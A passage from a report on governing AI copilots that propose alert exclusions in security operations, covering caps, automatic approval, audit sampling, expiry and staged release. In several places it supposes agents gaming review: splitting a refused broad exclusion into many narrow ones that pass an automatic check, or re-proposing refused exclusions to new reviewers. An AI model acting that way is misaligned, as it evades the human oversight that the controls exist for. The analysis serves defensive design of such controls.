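The simplest response is to limit how many proposals an agent may have open. With a cap of eight a day across all agents, reviews stay at 15 minutes and about eight harmful changes get through in a year instead of 35. A cap on each agent alone isn't enough, since a team can easily add another agent. The cap should also count exclusions rather than pull requests, because an agent limited to eight pull requests could put five exclusions in each.

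The drawback is that twelve possible exclusions a day go unproposed, and someone has to choose which. An agent that ranks them by alerts removed will put the broadest first, for the same reason that a backtest favours broad filters. The pipeline should therefore reduce each exclusion to its narrowest useful form before ranking it.

Requiring a minimum time saving would rule out many of the remaining proposals. Suppose an analyst spends two minutes on each alert and an exclusion needs two 15-minute approvals. The backup tool's 40 daily alerts take 80 minutes, so excluding them saves more than the 30 minutes of review on the first day. An exclusion that removes one alert a week saves 26 minutes over 13 weeks. If it expires after that, approving it takes more time than it saves, and the agent shouldn't propose it.

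Some proposed exclusions should instead become requests to change the behavior that triggers the alert. In *Prepare Your SOC for AI*, Lopes gives the example of a correct rule that alerts when someone logs in to a cloud account as the root user, which has unrestricted access. The rule fires every week because a colleague keeps using root for a job that doesn't need it. An exclusion would hide an intruder doing the same thing. Lopes recommends giving staff temporary access on request, so that any other root login becomes rare and suspicious again. This takes longer than an exclusion and needs another team's help, but no reviewer has to consider the same exclusion again next quarter.

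Merging duplicate proposals saves review time without leaving noisy alerts in place. When a program is new to a company, several agents may notice it in alerts from several rules and open a pull request for each. The facts about the program (who installed it, where it runs, who signed it) are the same in each one. If grouping turns 20 proposals into 12 reviews, a reviewer with two hours can spend ten minutes on each review instead of six.

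One mistaken decision on a group of proposals affects every rule in the group. A program may be harmless in a rule about encoded PowerShell and suspicious in a rule about reading LSASS memory. A reviewer should therefore check the shared facts once but approve a separate exclusion for each rule, which also lets the team revert one without the others. The pipeline should group proposals by exact fields such as the program's path and signer, because a language model asked to find similar proposals might put the real backup tool and the renamed copy together.

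An agent that runs every week may find the same noisy rule and propose an exclusion that a reviewer refused the week before. If it proposes a harmful exclusion three times, to reviewers who do not know of the earlier refusals and each catch it 60 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. At the 30 per cent catch rate of a six-minute review, the probability is 0.97. The pipeline should keep a list of refused exclusions, block exact repeats and show the earlier refusal beside any close variant.

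### Automatic approval of narrow changes

With a cap or a merge, a person still has to look at everything. Risk tiers go further by letting a script merge the safest proposals unread. The obvious candidates are exclusions that name one file and that only a privileged user could satisfy. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of what people no longer look at.

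In the example, the script would have to clear 12 of the 20 daily proposals for reviewers to have 15 minutes per review again. If it does, and only 5 of the year's 50 harmful proposals are among the 3,000 it merges, the reviewers see the other 45 and miss 40 per cent of them, or 18. A total of 23 harmful changes then get through, compared with 35 under six-minute reviews.

The benefit depends entirely on how well the script sorts. If *h* harmful proposals fall into the automatic tier, the number merged is:

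*h* + 0.4 × (50 − *h*) = 20 + 0.6*h*

This equals 35 when *h* is 25, so an automatic tier that receives half of the harmful proposals is already too loose. If the script sorted no better than chance, 30 of the 50 harmful proposals would land in the automatic tier and 38 would get through, so the team would have been better off with hurried reviews.

Fewer than 12 in 20 might qualify, since only 18.4 per cent of the SigmaHQ path exclusions were both narrow and protected. If copilots wrote exclusions in the same style, a script would clear fewer than four a day, and reviewers would have a little over seven minutes for each remaining proposal instead of six. The tier is worthwhile only if the agents write better exclusions than people have. They may well do so once proposals that specify a full path and a group of computers are merged immediately.

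That reward could also lead an agent that was refused a broad exclusion for a folder to propose a series of narrow ones instead, each for a single program in the folder. Each would pass the script, and together they would have nearly the same effect. The team can limit how many exclusions can be merged automatically for a rule before a person has to review the whole rule. Automatic merges also break SLSA's two-person rule, so a team that has promised an auditor or a customer that level of control can't use them. Exclusions with an expiry date come up for renewal, so a tier that merges 3,000 a year also creates up to 3,000 renewals.

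### Auditing a sample

If nobody reads the automatic merges, the team needs another way to find out how well the script works. It could properly review a random 10 per cent of them afterwards. In the example, that is 300 audits a year, which at 15 minutes each take 75 of the reviewers' 500 hours. That leaves just under 13 minutes for each of the eight daily reviews.

If auditors recognise every harmful exclusion they review, the chance that such an audit finds at least one of the 5 harmful merges is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, so the team would more likely than not audit for a whole year and find none. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one would require about 28 harmful merges. If auditors recognise only 60 per cent of the harmful exclusions they review, the chance of finding at least one of the 5 falls to 0.27, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 48 harmful merges.

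A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that automatic approval works. Even with perfect auditors, it shows only that there were fewer than 28 harmful merges, at the usual confidence level, and in this example the tier stops being worthwhile at 25. The team would need to audit somewhat more than 10 per cent, and find nothing, before it could conclude that the script does better than a six-minute review.

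Choosing the sample carefully helps much more than enlarging it. Lopes recommends oversampling unusual patterns and anything that touches valuable systems, because reviewers of a random sample spend most of their time on easy cases. Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 automatic merges affect important servers, and that 4 of the 5 harmful merges are among them. Auditing 240 of those 600 and 60 of the rest takes the same 75 hours as auditing 300 at random, but raises the chance of including at least one harmful merge from 0.41 to 0.87. If the team guesses wrong about where the harm is, the targeted sample will do worse than a random one, so some of the audits should stay random.

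Auditors should also look at refused proposals. Lopes suggests tracking separately how often a second review overturns approvals and refusals. A team that audits only what it merged will learn about harmful approvals but not about useful exclusions that tired reviewers refused.

Automatic merges need the most checking at the start. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos singles out the first 90 to 180 days as the time to review an autonomous system's decisions. He was talking about alert investigations, but the advice also suits automatic merges. At 12 merges a day, though, auditing every one would take three hours a day, more than the reviewers' entire time allowance. A team would have to limit automatic merging to two or three kinds of exclusion at first and add others as audit results come in.

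### A person approves every suppression

People disagree about which of these compromises to accept. Some would accept none, because they think even the narrowest suppression needs a person who can answer for it, for the same reasons that support a two-person rule. Open-source projects have moved in a similar direction with their policies on AI-written code. According to Rahman and colleagues, these policies generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

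Reviewing all 20 proposals for 15 minutes each takes five hours a day, or ten with two approvals, but the exclusions can save more time than that. If an average exclusion removes five alerts a day for 90 days, and each alert takes two minutes to handle, it saves analysts 15 hours for half an hour of review with two approvals. Detection engineers do the reviewing, so a manager has to move hours from the analysts to them.

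The main objection to compulsory approval is that reviewers may approve without reading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people silently approved about half of all pull requests, both before and after the volume rose. Lopes notes that a manager asked to confirm that a colleague's unusual action was legitimate can agree in two seconds, while refusing means an awkward conversation. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses an exclusion has to write down why and put up with the alerts. Automation bias adds to the problem, so a rule that a person must approve everything could leave the team with the results in the table's six-minute row and a record that resembles the 15-minute row.

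This position is therefore only as sound as the time limit it relies on. It works if reviewers can read every proposal, which in practice means capping their number.

### Automated checks replace most approvals

Codacy, which sells automated code checks, argues the opposite case for ordinary software in *Code Review Is Dead*. It proposes that every change pass formatting rules, security scanning and tests before it can be merged. People would review only the high-risk changes, then sample the rest after the merge and write a new check for any fault they found. Codacy cites Salesforce, where code volume rose by about 30 per cent while reviews took longer and reviewers' engagement with the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. It argues that requiring approval from an overloaded reviewer gives false confidence.

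Much of this applies to exclusions. A script compares every excluded path with the same list of protected folders, at any hour, and records the result. A person asked to do that 20 times a day will eventually skip a check. Codacy also suggests recording who owned the decision to accept a risk and which policies the pipeline enforced, which gives an auditor more information than a name beside the word "approved".

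The analogy fails when a change turns out to be a mistake. Codacy ends by asking how quickly a team can recover from a failed change. A team that merges faulty payment code hears from customers, reverts it and has mostly recovered. Reverting a bad exclusion restores future alerts but does nothing about an intruder who got in while it was live. Codacy's example of a safe change, a small function with 95 per cent test coverage, has no equivalent for exclusions either. A team can test every way of imitating the backup tool that it has thought of, but it can't measure what share of all the possible ways those tests cover.

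Codacy itself would keep human review for login and access controls, and for the files that instruct AI agents. Detection rules protect the same boundaries as access controls, and a copilot's notes are instructions to an AI agent. A strict reading of Codacy's list would therefore require a person to review most suppressions.

In practice, the choice between the two camps depends on the share of harmful proposals that the script would approve, which a team can estimate. In the worked example, automatic approval beats hurried review if that share is below half. It never merges fewer harmful proposals than 15-minute reviews of a capped queue, which let through only eight. But it removes more noise, and a team has to decide how many harmful exclusions that is worth.

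### Copilots investigate every alert

Others would avoid the queue by letting copilots handle the alerts that analysts have no time for, which would make most exclusions unnecessary. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, puts the load at more than 3,000 alerts a day for an enterprise. In the institute's 2025 survey, two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace, and in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. If a copilot can investigate all of them, a noisy rule uses computing time instead of analysts' attention, and the team can leave the rule unchanged.

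The Hacker News' *From Triage to Threat Hunts* (2026) makes this case, claiming that an AI system can investigate every alert with human-level accuracy before an analyst sees it. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, argues from Intezer's data on more than 25 million alerts that leaving low-severity alerts uninvestigated is no longer defensible. Both arguments favour products that do the investigating. These products do have one advantage over exclusions, because the alert from the intruder's laptop would still exist.

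The copilot still needs the knowledge that would have gone into the exclusions, such as the fact that the backup tool runs encoded PowerShell, and it learns this from a knowledge edit. *Detection Engineering in an AI-Driven SOC* (2026), by Prophet Security, which sells such a system, describes exceptions that have nothing to do with whether a rule is correct, such as a VPN policy for some users or service accounts that routinely set off a rule about credentials. It proposes moving these out of the rules and into a separate store of business context, where the security team can edit them without waiting for a detection engineer.

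Here is how the material might move:

| As an exclusion in a rule | As context for a copilot |
|---|---|
| This program, at this path, on the backup servers | The backup tool runs encoded PowerShell |
| These four service accounts | Our report accounts often fail to log in |
| Sign-ins through this VPN by the sales group | Sales staff may use the company's commercial VPN |

Prophet argues that keeping exceptions in a separate store makes them auditable, whereas nobody rereads the ones inside rules. That is a fair criticism of many rule sets, but a separate store is auditable only if it has an owner, a history and a review step, which a rule file in a repository already has. Adding an exception "without touching the rule" also skips the rule's tests and reviewers, including the engineer who was a bottleneck but might have asked which service accounts the exception covers.

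Replacing exclusions with notes may save little review time, or even add to it. Suppose 12 of the 20 daily exclusions become notes. If the notes are free text, each needs two approvals and a regression test, and the test described earlier took 2,000 investigations for a single sentence. Testing 12 notes a day would take 24,000 investigations, eight times the daily alert load that Fuchs gives for an enterprise. The team could test a day's notes together with 2,000 investigations, but if an attack then went undetected, it would have to find out which of the 12 notes was responsible. Structured notes with fixed conditions take much less work to test, but they are very close to exclusions.

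Investigating every alert doesn't stop new proposals from coming either. The Hacker News presents it as a way to find the rules that most need tuning, with the evidence to change them. Prophet Security notes that most products that do this charge for each investigation, and advises teams to rewrite or retire rules that produce little value. Lopes ran Google's triage agent on all his team's alert-handling workflows for about a month and found that it used far more than they had projected. He blames this on running the agent before cheaper steps that could have settled many alerts, and the team moved it later in the pipeline.

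Once cost matters, someone has to decide which rules get a deep investigation, a quick one or none. Lopes observes that this choice tends to end up in a configuration file that nobody owns and that whoever last complained about the bill adjusts. A setting that gives a rule no investigation is a suppression, so it belongs in the repository with the other suppressions.

A team also needs to plan for times when the copilot is unavailable or refuses a request. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responders needed to submit live attack commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The responders switched to a model on their own machines. If a team has deleted its exclusions and loses its copilot for a day, all the old noise returns at once. Lopes recommends a fixed time limit, after which the alert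 passes to a local model, and a second limit, after which it goes to a person. The team needs enough people to handle the alerts that reach them.

Accuracy remains the weakest point, as the missed attacks in the test by Tsegai and colleagues showed. Prophet recommends measuring accuracy for each rule against later human validation, and running simulated attacks that include alerts the copilot might play down because of its history. Few figures from either exercise have been published, and Prophet acknowledges that data from real deployments are still accumulating.

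Exclusions and copilots suit different alerts. The backup tool produces 40 identical records a day, and a few fixed fields describe them exactly, so an exclusion is easy to write, test and review. For a developer's coding agent, the record may contain nothing that distinguishes routine work from a stolen session, and a careful reviewer would refuse any exclusion wide enough to silence the alert. Sending those alerts to a copilot removes the hardest proposals from the reviewers' queue and leaves the ones they can judge in 15 minutes.

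## Expiry, monitoring and re-review after a change is live

An exclusion keeps hiding alerts until someone removes it, and people rarely do. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic over nine years of SigmaHQ history. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 of these revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider.

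### How long exclusions last

These counts don't show how long an exclusion lasts, because maintainers may still remove some of the recent ones. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An exclusion still in force when the data ended in April 2026 counts as having lasted at least until then. Of the 1,584 exclusions with a measurable duration, maintainers had removed 203.

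| Age of the exclusion | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

About half of the removals came within six months and three-quarters within a year. After two years there were almost none.

The true persistence is probably higher, because the method treats an exclusion as removed when the rule's exclusion counts fall back to their earlier level, even if the maintainer removed a different one. The figure can also be too low when an exclusion's spelling changes. The rule about Windows shadow copies gained 27 exclusions over its history, and 24 are still in force. The other three only changed spelling, for example from `dismhost.exe` to `\dismhost.exe`.

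Maintainers do not appear to have been quicker to revisit the exclusions that matter most, those on a rule that is the only cover for its ATT&CK technique. Of these 71 exclusions, 63 (89 per cent) are still in force, compared with 1,093 of the 1,268 (86 per cent) on rules with some overlap. A difference at least this large would appear about half the time by chance alone (p = 0.49). But the first group had only eight removals, so its true removal rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 21 per cent, and the data can't exclude a moderate difference in either direction.

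The rules around these exclusions keep changing. Long and Evans studied the 1,245 SigmaHQ rules with at least two revisions whose purpose GPT-5 could classify. In 56 per cent of them, some revisions widened coverage and others cut false positives. In 344 rules the direction reversed at least twice, and 201 of those were still alternating when the data ended. Because GPT-5 assigned the labels, the exact shares are uncertain, but an error of a few percentage points would not change the finding that many rules never settle.

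Long and Evans also found that 30.1 per cent of SigmaHQ rules with at least three years of history had their logic changed more than two years after they were written. So engineers do edit old rules, but they mostly leave the exclusions alone, and a team can't rely on ordinary maintenance as a substitute for re-review.

In that study, when maintainers undid a structural change in the next revision, the median time to do so was 114.5 hours. That median covers only changes that somebody reversed, and only 9.2 per cent of the edited rules had such a reversal, so it doesn't show that mistakes usually last about five days.

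### Why people leave them in place

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt its review. Analysts think about a rule when it fires, and an excluded record never makes it fire. This would explain why removals come early, while someone still remembers the change, and why having no other rule for the technique makes no visible difference. They say the explanation is consistent with the data, but they did not test it.

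Some old exclusions may persist because they are still needed. The backup tool, for example, may still run encoded PowerShell three years later. The study doesn't show how many old exclusions are still needed, because it covers only rule text and not any organisation's computers. Old exclusions also persist because usually nobody has the job of removing them.

The study is a preprint about one public repository of human-written rules. The repository's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations but don't see any organisation's alerts, so a company's own engineers might notice a stale exclusion sooner. One rater checked the test that found the exclusions, and at the precision he measured, about 1,359 of the 1,642 additions are real. The ratio of additions to withdrawals is more reliable than either count. Since August 2024, Sigma has also had separate filter files that apply to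 many rules at once, and the study may miss exclusions in those.

### What faster addition does

Nobody has tracked AI-written exclusions for three years, so the nearest available guide is how long exclusions last in SigmaHQ. Exclusions there were in force for an average of 978 of their first 1,095 days. At that rate, a team that adds ten exclusions a day for three years would end with about 9,780 in force (10 × 978), out of 10,950 added. The team would pass SigmaHQ's nine-year total in under six months.

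Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that keeping it becomes a decision. How much this helps depends on how many exclusions people renew. Suppose every exclusion expires after 90 days and reviewers renew a share *q* of those that expire. In the long run, the number expiring each day equals the number approved each day, *A*. The approvals consist of ten new exclusions plus the renewals:

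*A* = 10 + *qA*, so *A* = 10 / (1 − *q*)

Each approval keeps an exclusion in force for 90 days, so the stock is 90 × 10 / (1 − *q*).

| Share renewed (*q*) | Approvals a day | Exclusions in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,800 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 9,000 |

These are long-run levels, and with *q* at 0.9 the stock is still only about 6,500 after three years. If reviewers renew everything, the stock grows without limit, and after three years the team has 120 renewals a day on top of the ten new exclusions.

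Expiry therefore keeps the stock of exclusions small only if most of them lapse. If reviewers renewed exclusions as readily as SigmaHQ's maintainers have left them in place, *q* would be at least 0.93 and approvals would eventually pass 140 a day. *q* may well be lower, because under expiry an exclusion lapses unless someone does the work of renewing it. But reviewers who can renew with one click will probably renew nearly everything, and a copilot that drafts a convincing renewal request for each exclusion would have the same effect.

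The formula can also be used to check a plan against reviewers' time. The two reviewers in the earlier example can handle eight proposals a day. With a 90-day lifetime, they could keep at most 8 × 90 = 720 exclusions in force, whatever the renewal rate, even if they worked every day of the year. A 180-day lifetime raises the limit to 1,440, but a bad exclusion could then stay in force for twice as long before anyone looks at it. A sensible compromise is a long lifetime for exclusions that name one protected file on a few computers, and a short one for the rest.

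Expiry dates should also be spread out. An agent told to add them may set every one to the end of the quarter. If 900 exclusions expire on the same day, those two reviewers need 112 days to get through them all, and the team will be tempted to extend the whole batch.

### Letting unused exclusions lapse

Many exclusions can expire without review because they no longer do anything. The best measurements come from ordinary software, where developers can use comments in the code to silence warnings from static analysers, which are programs that search source code for likely mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 1,873 such comments in the latest versions of ten Python projects. Of these, 50.8 per cent no longer hid any warning, for example because developers had fixed the underlying problem and left the comment behind.

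Leftover suppressions like these can become harmful. Among 1,537 histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a comment came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 warnings in all. Six of those comments had previously hidden nothing. Comments that covered an entire file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up only 104 of the 1,873 comments. An old exclusion for a program the company has uninstalled poses a similar risk, because an intruder can reuse the program's name.

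Administrators of Microsoft's email filter can create allow entries, which let through senders or links that the filter would otherwise block. *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* (SehrishKhan, 2024) describes an option that removes an entry 45 days after its last use. An entry counts as used only when the filter classifies an item as malicious and the entry overrides that classification. In the post's example, an administrator creates an entry on 1 July, the filter keeps classifying the sender as malicious until 29 July, and the system removes the entry on 12 September. The system raises an alert when it removes an entry.

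A detection team could copy this by counting an exclusion as last used when a record last matched both the rule's selection and its filter. Exclusions for rare jobs could expire between runs. For example, a backup job that runs only at the end of the year would lose its exclusion every February and set off alerts the next December, but that mistake is visible and easy to correct.

This kind of expiry removes unused exclusions but not one that an intruder is using, because each use restarts the 45 days. Exclusions still in use also need a fixed date for a person to review them.

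Fixed expiry dates annoy people, and they may be most annoying where review matters most. In *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Bennett (2025) explains that his company uses DocuSign, an online document-signing service, but the filter quarantines many of its messages because criminals also use DocuSign for phishing. His allow entry lasts at most 45 days, after which staff stop receiving the messages until he repeats the process, so he asks for an entry that never expires. An entry that admits everything from a service popular with phishers is worth reviewing regularly, though his irritation is understandable.

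Microsoft has also dealt with this kind of complaint by extending entries automatically. If an allow entry was about to expire and the filter still hadn't learned that the sender was legitimate, Microsoft added 30 days. This saves administrators work, but it renews an entry because the filter still doesn't recognize the sender as legitimate. Security teams should instead let exclusions lapse when nobody answers.

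A reviewer deciding on a renewal also needs new evidence. If the request only repeats the original 1,200 closed alerts, the reviewer will most likely repeat the original decision. To get new evidence, the team can switch the exclusion off for one day before the decision and have analysts judge the alerts that appear. For the backup tool, this takes 80 minutes of analysts' time every 90 days. It also briefly restores the alerts that, according to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, would have prompted a review.

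### Watching what a suppression hides

Hu and colleagues could count useless comments only because the analyser they studied, Pylint, can list every warning it is suppressing along with the comment responsible. Most detection rules don't keep such a list, but a team can produce one by running a second copy of each rule with a different last line:

```yaml
  condition: selection and filter
```

A copy of the rule with the condition `selection and filter` finds exactly the records that the exclusion hides, because the original rule alerts on `selection and not filter`. The copy writes these records to a log with the exclusion's ID and raises no alert. For a copilot's notes, the equivalent log records each alert the copilot closes, the notes it had loaded and the model version. The log uses storage and computing time, and should be kept for at least as long as the exclusion is live. Otherwise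 an investigator who discovers a bad exclusion after a year can't find out what it hid.

Someone then has to review part of the log. A team can do this by mixing a random share of the hidden matches into the analysts' queue as ordinary alerts. Analysts shouldn't know that a match came from behind an exclusion, or see the copilot's verdict or the reason for the exclusion, because they would then expect the alert to be harmless. The team can also add a few records of known attacks to check that analysts are still reviewing alerts carefully.

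Suppose a team has 900 exclusions that each hide five matches a day, or 4,500 in total. Sampling 1 per cent of these matches adds 45 alerts a day, which take 90 minutes to review at two minutes each. But any particular match, such as the single alert from an intruder's laptop, has only a 1 per cent chance of being sampled. Even if none of the 4,050 matches sampled over 90 days is malicious, the team can conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about three hidden matches a day are malicious. Random sampling can expose an exclusion that hides a great deal of bad activity, but it is a poor way to catch a careful intruder.

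A better scheme also groups hidden matches by computer and program folder, as in the backtest report, and always sends an analyst the first match from a new group. After a month of matches from four backup servers, a match from a laptop's downloads folder would go straight to an analyst. The exclusion would still remove almost all of the noise, since the backup servers would stop producing new groups within days. The random sample would still be the only check on attackers who work entirely within an existing group, for example from a compromised backup server.

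Alarms on volume catch other problems. A sharp rise in an exclusion's matches may mean an intruder has found it or somebody has installed the program on many more computers. A fall to zero may mean the company has retired the program, so the exclusion can be removed. It may also mean a log source has renamed a field, in which case the 40 daily alerts will probably come back. Volume alarms won't catch a single extra match, because 41 matches in a day is too close to the usual 40.

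The more exclusions a team has, the less sensitive these alarms can be. If each alarm has a one in 1,000 chance of going off on a normal day, 900 exclusions produce about one false alarm a day, and the 9,780 from the earlier calculation produce about ten. Too many exclusions would therefore create a new alert problem, with pressure to suppress these alarms too.

### Re-testing notes when the model changes

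A new model may apply every existing note differently, so the team should run its regression set on the new model before switching and compare the verdicts with the old model's.

When a verdict gets worse after a model change, the team can look for the cause by rerunning the case with the new model and no notes. Suppose the old model wrongly closes the laptop alert in one run out of ten and the new one does so in seven. If the errors disappear without the notes, the new model is applying a note more widely than the old one did, and someone should rewrite or delete that note. If the errors remain, the new model itself is worse at this kind of alert.

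Testing each note separately would be far too slow, so a team with 300 free-text notes can test them all together. If a case fails, the team can find the cause by removing half the notes, then half of those that could still be responsible, and so on. Nine rounds are enough to find one responsible note among 300, and each round reruns only the cases that failed. The search takes longer if two notes cause the failure together. It is much easier for notes with fixed conditions, because the pipeline already has a record of which ones it loaded for the failing alert.

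Notes can also expire when the model changes. The team automatically renews each note if the results stay the same on every case that loads it, and sends the rest to a person for review. The team needs to know about the change in advance, so a contract with a copilot vendor should require notice and a period when both versions are available.

### Staged release

Software companies often release a change to a small group of computers first and widen the group only if nothing goes wrong. Detection content doesn't always get the same treatment. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty content update to its sensor, the monitoring program its customers run on their computers. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of Windows devices worldwide.

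According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the failure built up as follows:

1. In February 2024 the company added a new type of detection to the sensor, for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to talk to each other. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch, because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.
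3. On 19 July the company released content with a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked new content assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, and passed it.
4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, so Windows crashed with it.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed didn't recover by themselves. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

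CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released detection content faster. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the July update based on its March test, its trust in the content checker and the success of four earlier releases. None of those releases had used the 21st field. A clean backtest can similarly make an exclusion seem safer than it is.

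After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing content in stages. A new item goes first to a small trial group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, called rings. At each ring, the company waits and collects measurements before expanding the release, and it withdraws the item if the results look bad. Customers also gained more control over when and where they receive updates.

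Staged rollout would do little to stop a bad exclusion. CrowdStrike expects it to limit crashes, spikes in false positives and performance problems, which are all visible within minutes or hours. Monitoring for those problems would not reveal a missed detection. If a team released the filename filter to a tenth of its laptops, the number of alerts there would stay the same or fall, so the release would look successful at every stage.

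An exclusion needs a first stage in which it hides nothing. The team installs it as a label, so the rule keeps alerting and the pipeline marks the alerts the exclusion would have removed. Analysts handle these alerts as usual, without seeing the mark. If the laptop alert arrives during this stage, an analyst judges it with no copilot verdict attached, and the team can compare that judgement with what the exclusion would have done. For the backup tool, a week of this takes analysts a little over nine hours, which is a lot for one exclusion but reasonable for one that will cover thousands of computers. During a flood of alerts, the team would have to skip this stage and rely on the short emergency exclusion.

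Releasing an exclusion to one group of computers at a time is useful if the groups differ from each other. A company that monitors hundreds of customers can switch one on for five of them and compare the matches it hides before extending it to the rest, some of whom may never have run the software concerned. A team with four identical backup servers would learn almost nothing by starting with one.

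Knowledge edits suit staged release better, because the copilot can run twice on the same alert. For a trial period, the pipeline runs the copilot with and without the new note on each alert that would load it, and uses only the verdict reached without the note. People then review the alerts where the verdicts differ. For the note about encoded PowerShell, those would include the backup server alerts whose verdicts the note is supposed to change, and any laptop alerts whose verdicts it also changed.
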